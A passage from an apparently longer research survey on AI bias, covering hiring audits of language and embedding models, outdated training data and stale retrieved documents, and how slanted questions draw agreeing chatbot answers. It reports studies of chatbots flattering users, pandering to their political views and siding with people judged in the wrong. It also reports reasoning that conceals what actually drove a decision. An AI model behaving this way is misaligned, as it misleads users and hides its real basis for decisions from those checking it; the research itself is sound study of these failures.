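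Other embedding models favour other groups. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri, Chen and colleagues report that the top group was most often White women with a Cohere model and White men with a Mistral model. Across four models, changing the name to one associated with another race or gender pushed a résumé out of the top five almost half the time. But typing errors and altered line breaks sometimes moved résumés about as much. A large shift in ranking after a name change is therefore poor evidence of prejudice unless the test also measures the effect of trivial edits.

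### Audits that find the opposite preference

Chatbots that give a yes or no to each applicant often show the opposite bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White people. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.12% of the total.

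None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points (Llama 3.1 8B), and four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, including Claude 3 Haiku by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for either race or gender.

Post-training is the most plausible reason for the change, because developers have worked hard to remove open discrimination. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and a single model represents all of 2023, but Törnberg's results support the explanation. The 19 models that penalised the dialect all rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable, by 3 points on average, while 18 of them rated the same people as less self-disciplined. He suggests that developers have overcorrected for names and hiring, where auditors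 usually look, and have left other stereotypes alone. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested were later trained differently, to bring matching texts closer together, which was less likely to reverse their bias.

The prompt also affects how much bias a model shows. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. When they added a description of Meta's company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Cutting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference to the preference.

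The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision about a résumé when the researchers changed only the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

The same model can pass one audit and fail another. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in Llama 3.3 70B, but *FAIRE* (2025), which tested it on résumés with altered names or activities, found that the model marked down Black and Asian candidates. Findings also depend on which outcome is measured. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them. An employer who checked only the hiring decisions would conclude that the system favoured women and miss the pay gap.

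### Real, exaggerated and invented disparities

Researchers need a measurement from outside the model to tell whether it reproduces a real disparity, exaggerates it or invents one. For hiring, Gao and colleagues use a field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applications with white names, so GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points was about a third larger. An earlier experiment in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, found a gap of 3.2 points, and by that measure GPT-3.5 understated the discrimination.

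Studies of AI-generated images often use the workforce as a benchmark. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 images from four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics. Depending on the comparison, women's average share of the images was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the jobs. Even in historically female occupations, 57.6% of the images showed men. Chen and colleagues found that women were overrepresented in stories by language models, so a result for one kind of model may not apply to another.

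| Output | Gap in the output | Outside benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's hiring decisions | 2.1 points in favour of White names | 1.6 points in favour of White names | Reproduced and somewhat exaggerated |
| Llama 3.1 8B's hiring decisions | 3.0 points in favour of Black names | 1.6 points in favour of White names | Reversed |
| Stable Diffusion's images | Women's share 20 to 46 points too low | Women's share of each occupation | Exaggerated, and reversed in some jobs |
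| GPT-4o mini's résumés | Women 1.6 years younger | No systematic age difference | Invented |

A model can also create a disparity through its own decisions, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. For example, suppose two groups are equally skilled and a hiring system happens to choose a good worker from one of them first. If it then keeps hiring from that group, it never collects evidence that the other group is just as skilled.

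When two résumés are identical, equal treatment requires a gap of zero, whatever real employers do, so matching the benchmark doesn't make a decision fair. Gao and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a preference for Black or female applicants is also a bias.

### What the remedies change

Removing hostile text leaves fewer slurs and insults for a model to learn. It does not remove inoffensive material such as a photograph of a young female lawyer, which still adds to the association between women and youth. Toxicity filters also remove harmless writing by minorities, so the model is trained on fewer examples of their dialects in ordinary use. The experiment by Yahia and colleagues with Reddit showed that leaving out a whole website is not a reliable remedy either. A stronger test of filtering would be to train two models, one with the hostile text and one without, and put both through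 a résumé audit.

Adding counter-stereotypical examples directly changes the frequencies in the training data. In the earlier corpus with 80 male professors and 20 female ones, 60 more sentences about female professors would bring the prediction to 50%. Those sentences might do little to change predictions about surgeons and nothing to reduce prejudice against a dialect. More diversity does not always make output more accurate. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) notes that Google's Gemini once drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

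In a related method, Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, using each model's own ratings of the standard English version as the target. This reduced the bias on some traits when the models rated one tweet at a time. The improvement was unreliable when they compared two tweets, and the bias remained strong when the prompt named the dialect.

Instructions not to discriminate are easy to add and work in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks found that four versions failed once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The two instructions tested in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* did not reliably reduce bias, and sometimes the result was worse than with no instruction.

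Post-training has probably had the largest effect on explicit tests and on hiring decisions based on names. GPT-5.4-mini's results suggest that post-training can bring the gaps in these areas close to zero without reversing them. Post-training has not removed the prejudice against dialect and may add to it. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models often preferred standard English to African American English.

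Another approach changes the model's internal calculations while it reads a résumé. Karvonen and Marks gave models texts that differed in race or gender, averaged the internal numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which the model represents race or gender. When the model reads a new résumé, software shifts its internal numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

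The method usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5, even when a candidate's college was the only clue to race. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. It needs access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer who rents a closed model can't use it. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on differences between Black and White candidates and between men and women, not on dialect or age.

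## Outdated sources: why models repeat what is no longer true

A page can be fair and accurate when it is published and become wrong later. Tax rates change, courts overturn rulings and doctors abandon treatments, but the old pages usually stay online. AI companies often publish a training cutoff, the date on which a model's training data ends. Much of what the model learned can be years older than that, although users may assume its knowledge is current up to the cutoff.

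### What a cutoff date leaves out

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that best matches what a model has learned from a given source. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured several models' perplexity on each version. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff, because a model best predicts text that resembles its training data.

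The model RedPajamas was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's effective cutoff was mid-2019. More than 80% of its Wikipedia training text came from versions older than 2023. A new web crawl collects many old pages, including out-of-date copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Software that removes duplicates can miss copies that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers.

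Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 by design, and Pythia's effective cutoff matched that month. A version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier cutoff.

Models also have little text to learn from about events in the last months before the cutoff. News reports appear immediately, but textbooks, analyses and passing mentions accumulate over years.

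Later studies have tested models on facts with known dates. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial and economic news from January 2023 to September 2026. It estimated the month in which each model's accuracy finished falling to a lower level.

| Model | Company's stated cutoff | Month accuracy reached its lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
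| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |

The last column shows when the decline in accuracy ended, so the agreement in the first three rows is less reassuring than it looks. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall eight months earlier, in October 2025. The date also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy. The results for the two GPT models fit a warning in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff. Only the model's release date is a firm upper limit on how recent its knowledge can be.

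Other models' knowledge ends well before their stated cutoff dates. Qian, Wang and colleagues tested models on US inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026). Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy was no better than chance on data from after mid-2021. Exact monthly figures are a hard test, so the model may know more about prominent events from those years.

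Asking the model which facts it knows doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5 answered 76% of the main test questions correctly but labeled only 38% of the facts as known. For the facts it labeled as unknown, it still answered 61% of the questions correctly, while guessing would give about 27%.

### 950 old documents and 50 new ones

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about who runs a company. Of these, 950 name the former chief executive and 50 name the current one. As in the example of the professors, the model learns these proportions, so it gives the former chief executive a probability of 95%, even though the correct answer is in the training data.

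Including a date in the question can make a current answer more likely. Suppose 75 of the documents are dated after the change of leadership, of which 45 name the new chief executive and 30 repeat old text. If the question says "as of 2026" and the model relies only on those 75 documents, the probability that it gives the current name rises from 5% to 45/75, or 60%.

Developers could instead give newer documents more weight in training. If they knew which 50 documents were right, counting each one 19 times would produce an even split, since 50 × 19 = 950. In practice they are more likely to know only the dates. If they count all 75 recently dated documents 19 times, the current name gets

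(45 × 19 + 5) / (75 × 19 + 925) = 860/2,350, or about 37%.

However large the weight, the share can't exceed 60%, because the 30 pages of recycled text gain weight too.

Real models don't follow document counts this exactly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model will recall it, but *LMEnt* (2025) reports that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets. When a fact appears in training may also matter.

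*TiMoE* (2025) tested a stricter use of dates. It divided the training text by period, trained a small model on each part, and excluded any model whose data was newer than the year in the question. This produced about 15% fewer answers that did not fit the year. But the dates showed when each document was collected, not when it was written, so an old page in a new crawl counted as new.

### When a model knows the new fact but gives the old one

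A model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer fact. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small open models on 8,746 changes of office, such as a new head of state or football coach. In 4 to 10% of the changes for which a model had evidently learned the new name, it preferred the former office-holder but could produce the new one when given a date. Starting the question with a date recovered the new name in 61 to 81% of these cases.

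The problem can be much worse when one event changes thousands of facts. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models in *ViAdminShift* and found knowledge of the reform in at least 20. They then gave these 20 models the old address of a local area and asked which province it was in. Fourteen of them named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers.

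Adding "as of" and a recent month raised that figure to 100% for six of the 20 models, but only to 20% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The position of the date also mattered. Many chatbots receive today's date in a system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. With the date there and step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of answers. With the date in the question and reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

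An old address may suggest that the user wants the old province. This seems to explain some answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which usually put the new province first when the question used an area's new name. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform. Dates can also cause new errors. When the question included a date, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 assigned a neighbouring province to some areas that the reform had not changed.

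### Retracted research

Journals retract, or withdraw, published papers for reasons such as fraud or serious mistakes. Copies of these papers and news stories about them often remain online without the retraction notice.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate the quality of 217 well-known papers, 30 times each. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or other problems. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and it answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

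Some of the retractions may have come after the model's cutoff, and the model was asked to rate the papers, not to say whether they had been retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) avoided both problems by asking three open models directly about 161 prominent papers retracted before October 2023. Working offline, GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

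The models rarely called papers in good standing retracted, doing so in about 0.1% of usable answers when given the full text. However, their explanations for real retractions were often wrong, and many of their denials consisted only of a statement that the abstract did not mention a retraction.

Online tools can look up a paper's status, but they don't do so reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) gave nine free tools five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers, from an overview of the topic to an explanation of the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. The research tools SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus did so for none. Each tool's topic overviews included between two and eight of the retracted papers without a warning. Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools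 precisely, but every tool made mistakes.

### Superseded medicine, law and software

Outdated medical sources can also be discriminatory. For example, a formula for estimating kidney function used to include a correction for race. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* explains that the formula overestimated kidney function in Black patients, which could delay their referral to a specialist or a transplant. A US task force's work led to a formula without race. When the hospital group Mass General Brigham adopted a race-neutral formula, it reclassified one in three of its Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

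Decades of articles containing abandoned ideas about race remain available as training text. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial models on eight scenarios designed to reveal such ideas. The models repeated debunked claims about race, according to *Same child, different risk*, a more recent study of childhood obesity.

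That result is now three years old, but newer models still have trouble with recent changes in medicine. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the legal cases is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn *Chevron*, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

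Twelve models answered questions almost perfectly when the medical reversals had happened years before their training. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, 76% for GPT-4o and 61% for Qwen2.5 7B. The questions about recent reversals may also have been harder, so recency may not explain the whole gap.

### Does live search help?

When Ahmed and colleagues gave four open models an up-to-date document, the models followed it 97 to 100% of the time. But they often followed outdated documents too. On questions each model had answered correctly without help, one outdated document made a Llama model answer wrongly 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Newer models are also vulnerable. An outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

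The date on a document did little to prevent this. In 50 cases, the researchers kept the old document the same and varied only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, and the answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. The larger models could apply an expiry date but did not infer one from the year of publication.

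A real search may return old and new pages together. Phan and Nguyen gave models matching passages from before and after the Vietnamese reform. Seven small models that hadn't learned about the reform gave the outdated answer 14 to 30% of the time, and adding dates to the passages lowered that rate by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that had already learned about the reform gave the outdated answer at most 5% of the time. Those models were also larger or came from other companies, so that may not be the only reason for their lower rate.

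Models sometimes answer from memory even when the prompt contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with invented facts, such as London as the answer to a question about Poland. Models tended to rely more on memory if they were larger or if the subject was common in training text. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, models used up-to-date documents almost perfectly, possibly because a plausible change in medical advice is less at odds with training data than an invented fact about a famous country. Models could still answer from memory when a very well-known fact has truly changed.

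A search system can rank newer pages higher so that the model receives fewer outdated ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking method that combined relevance, date and signs that a newer document had replaced an older one. It reduced the errors caused by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated pages up the ranking.

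Rankers can also favour a page merely because it looks new. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes a test in which language models ranked the same 100 passages twice, the second time with invented dates. The dates rose by one year per passage, from 1926 for the one originally ranked first to 2025 for the one ranked last, so ranking by newest date alone would have reversed the order. The models moved passages with newer dates up the list but did not reverse it. A site owner could exploit this preference by changing the date on an old page without updating its contents.

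### Outdated attitudes

Dates help identify outdated facts because many facts changed on a known day. Vietnam's old provinces ceased to exist on 1 July 2025, and a medical body can announce that it has withdrawn a formula. Dates help less with outdated attitudes, which rarely change on a particular day. The belief that race is a biological category outlasted the kidney formula, and someone can still repeat it on a page published today.

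Giving newer text more weight will therefore reduce a prejudice only if newer text expresses it less often. Older text may contain more open stereotypes, but recent images and articles can carry the same associations. Adding "as of 2026" can help a model list the current provinces, but it doesn't address a tendency to judge a writer's intelligence by dialect.

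## Confirmation bias in users: how slanted questions get agreeing answers

Including an assumption in a question can make the answer more likely to agree with it. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them might search for "caffeine health risks" and find pages about insomnia and a racing heart. If they then decide that the evidence is against coffee, they have overlooked the fact that they searched only for risks.

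Confirmation bias of this kind requires three steps. The user asks a question that reflects a belief they already hold, the system answers the question as asked, and the user counts the answer as independent evidence. Any of these steps can fail to happen. People may ask neutral questions, a chatbot may mention the other side, and readers may be skeptical of a one-sided answer.

### How beliefs influence search terms

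*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and future gas prices, and then wrote search terms to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned.

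Between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. They tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 for caffeine and crime rates to 0.24 for the economic effects of coronavirus. When 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Even then, beliefs accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the terms' direction.

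Few people seem to do this on purpose. Only 8% of those who chose their own food or drink said they had written the search term to confirm a belief, and leaving them out lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.31. An unnoticed slant in an honest question may therefore be more common than the deliberate rewording that the University of Illinois Library describes, although people don't always know or admit their motives.

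### What one-sided results do to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky tested whether search terms change beliefs by randomly assigning 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase they had used. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates, a fairly small effect, to 1.39 for nuclear energy, a very large one. When 251 other people saw identical, balanced results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the phrase alone did not cause the gap.

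In another study, 674 people typed their own query about a food or drink into a custom search engine. Whatever they typed, it returned Google results for either the item's health benefits or its health risks. People who saw the benefits rated the item's health effects at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.62 for people who saw the risks. Both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant, so they had little reason to look further.

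The results can also affect what people do. In the Netherlands, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who read about risks.

These experiments gave everyone one-sided results, but many people's own search terms are neutral. A study of 751 people came closer to ordinary use by letting half of them search for information about caffeine in their own words. The other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, a person who started one point more favourable to caffeine than someone else ended up 0.64 points more favourable. With the balanced search term, the figure was 0.55. The researchers estimated that the slant of people's own search terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64.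 So although slanted searches can change beliefs a lot, they explain only a small part of why people keep the views they started with.

Leung and Urminsky also showed people ChatGPT's answers to slanted queries. Beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy again differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. But that test used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

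### Do newer chatbots follow the slant?

A model might respond to the user's opinion or to the wording of the request. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on ten topics ranging from abortion to the angles of a triangle. In some prompts, the user stated a belief and then asked whether it, or its opposite, was true. Because the study tested each belief along with its opposite, a model that ignored the user's stated belief would agree with it about half the time. The models agreed 47% to 57% of the time, so stating an opinion made little difference.

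In other prompts, users asked the model to focus on evidence that supported their view, or on evidence that challenged it. The model's final yes or no matched the side they asked for in 59% of Claude's answers and 84% of Gemini's, with the other models in between. The rates were 63% to 75% even for settled facts in biology, physics and mathematics. The prompts probably exaggerated the effect because they required a yes or no, whereas in an ordinary conversation a model can list the arguments for a false claim and still say that it is false.

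Patients often word their questions in ways that suggest an answer. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about them in opposite ways, such as whether a treatment works and whether it does not work. A model's two answers reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time when it was asked the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when it was asked opposite questions. Opposite wording therefore added about 4 percentage points of disagreement to the 24 points that occurred anyway.

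The slant added 7.7 points of disagreement when the simulated patient kept pressing the same view over four turns, compared with 3.0 for single questions. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers gave the models the same documents for every wording, while a real search might find different ones for each. A model's average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of nine open models, found that high accuracy on each wording did not guarantee consistent answers across wordings.

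*AI Pandering* (2026) reports a much stronger effect over whole conversations. Language models played users with various political outlooks, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different users. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views. Real people may argue less persistently than a model playing a role, but both this audit and the medical study suggest that a long conversation carries more risk than a single opinion.

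### Chat compared with web search

People may also ask more slanted questions when talking to a chatbot than when using a search engine. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used one of two chatbots based on GPT-4, only one of which linked to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

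For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that leaned against their existing view from the share that leaned towards it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. Since people asked only three or four questions each, this amounts to roughly one extra slanted question for every two people. This may be because people write to chatbots in full sentences, which express an opinion more easily than a few keywords.

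The extra slant did not change people's stated attitudes, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But when everyone then read one article they agreed with and one they disagreed with, chatbot users favoured the one they agreed with by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for web search users.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared neutral chatbots with ones set up to share or oppose the user's view. People's queries leaned towards their own view by 43 percentage points when the chatbot shared it, compared with 16 when the chatbot was neutral. Users of the agreeing chatbot did not rate it as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one. A chatbot that opposed the user's view did not make queries more balanced, although there were signs that it made users' essays less one-sided.

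There appears to be no direct replication with newer models, but related experiments offer some support. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked for live events using chat, ordinary search filters, or both. Those who could only chat took longer and were less satisfied, while adding chat to the filters did almost no harm. The chat-only users had to write queries based on what they believed was available, and the results reflected those beliefs.

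Chatbot users may also check answers less than people who use search engines. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes one experiment in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than people using Google, and another in which people felt more successful with Bing's chatbot than with its search engine. The chatbot users did not perform worse in either experiment. Checking less does little harm when the answer is good, but it makes a one-sided answer harder to notice.

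### How a rational user can be misled

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. They assume that the user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and tells the chatbot their current hypothesis. An impartial chatbot replies with examples from the real world, while a sycophantic one, without the user knowing, replies with examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true.

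Suppose a user is trying to guess the hidden rule behind sets of three numbers and thinks two rules are equally likely. The true rule is "any even numbers", and the other is "even numbers that rise by two". Suppose also that 10% of the sets the true rule produces rise by two. If the user guesses the second rule, the sycophantic chatbot shows them a set that fits it, such as 8-10-12. A set that rises by two is ten times as likely under the guessed rule as under the true one, so the user's confidence in the guess rises from 50% to 10/11, about 91%. Another such set raises it to 100/101, about 99%.

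The user has made no error in reasoning, but the chatbot based its examples on the user's guess, so they would have been the same whatever the true rule was. About 90% of the time, an impartial chatbot would have shown a set that broke the guessed rule, and one such set is enough to disprove the guess.

Across many users, the average belief doesn't move at all. Suppose half of them guess each rule. Those who guess the wrong one end up 91% confident in it. Of those who guess the true rule, 90% see a set that rules out the wrong one, while the other 10% happen to see a set that rises by two and also end up 91% confident in the wrong rule. The average confidence in the wrong rule is then

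0.5 × 91% + 0.5 × 10% × 91% = 50%,

exactly where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses, provided that users guess each one as often as its probability suggests. Individuals grow more certain, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

The user in this argument trusts the chatbot to be impartial. A user who knew how it chose its examples would learn nothing from them, but wouldn't be misled either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) analyses a related case, in which the chatbot sometimes picks the reply that will most strengthen the user's current view, even if it has to invent a fact.

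### Testing the argument with a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another set of numbers. The chatbot was GPT-5.1, with different instructions for different groups.

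| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 (no instructions on choosing examples) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used default GPT-5.1. The default model's results did not differ significantly from those of a version told to confirm people's guesses. This fits the theory but doesn't explain why the model behaves this way. One possible cause is that raters preferred agreement during training.

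People whose examples contradicted their guesses found the rule more often than people whose examples fitted them (14.1% against 8.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that contradicting people helps them find the rule. A set such as 2-8-14 refutes "rises by two", but it still suggests that the numbers have to rise. Random sets can refute several wrong guesses at once.

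The confidence results are clearer. Most people in every group failed to find the rule, but those who saw random examples usually became much less sure of their answer. More of them also left early, and about 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose examples fitted their guesses. Even if everyone who left is counted as a failure, about a quarter of the random group found the rule, far more than with the default model.

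A fifth version of the chatbot praised people enthusiastically but had no instructions about which numbers to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so the choice of examples may matter more than flattery. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found something similar in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes to this system, while a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. Both experiments were on subjects most people have no strong views about, and attitudes on familiar political issues may be harder to change.

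### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to people's strong views about their own quarrels. It reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

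These percentages count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the person had done. For a typical model, that was 885 of the answers to 3,027 advice requests. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, people who believed a human had written the advice trusted it more than people who believed an AI had, but they were no more influenced by it.

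The chatbots' wording may help to explain why people trusted them. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the sycophantic and critical chatbots as equally objective. The models rarely said outright that users were right. One user had pretended to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, and the model called this "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

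The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral group, so they don't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also don't show what would have happened without a chatbot, which matters because a sycophantic chatbot can still leave people better informed than they were.

### Evidence that chatbots can correct beliefs

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision problems, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, while another group did not use AI. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it.

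Even so, the chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made them slightly more accurate on problems with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the outcome, 82% expected it to push people further apart. A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, brought people together less, but its users ended up no further apart than people who used no AI.

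These results are compatible with those from the number puzzle. The sycophantic chatbot still mentioned facts and opposing arguments, and people's views moved closer together when it mentioned more of them. In the puzzle, a chatbot that only confirmed people's guesses gave them nothing that could prove them wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people allow for some flattery, as shoppers do with a salesperson's enthusiasm. This fits the finding that frequent AI users' views moved closer together than other people's did.

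The evidence on politics is also mixed. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people in which sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that chatbots without special instructions had no such effect. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot can therefore correct a belief by presenting the evidence against it, but a default model may not present that evidence unless the user asks.

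### Should a chatbot just answer the question?

A system that answers the question as asked is arguably doing its job. Someone with a heart condition may have good reason to ask only about the risks of caffeine, and a novelist who wants arguments for a character's mistaken theory doesn't need a rebuttal. Leung and Urminsky give the example of a tourist who wants to know the Eiffel Tower's opening hours and doesn't need to know its height.

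Users can also dislike being challenged. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the unmodified model 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. But people who used the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

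Users may not want as much agreement as possible. The sycophantic versions scored no better with users than the unmodified model, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot, but only over one that disapproved of what the user had done.

### Broader answers as a remedy

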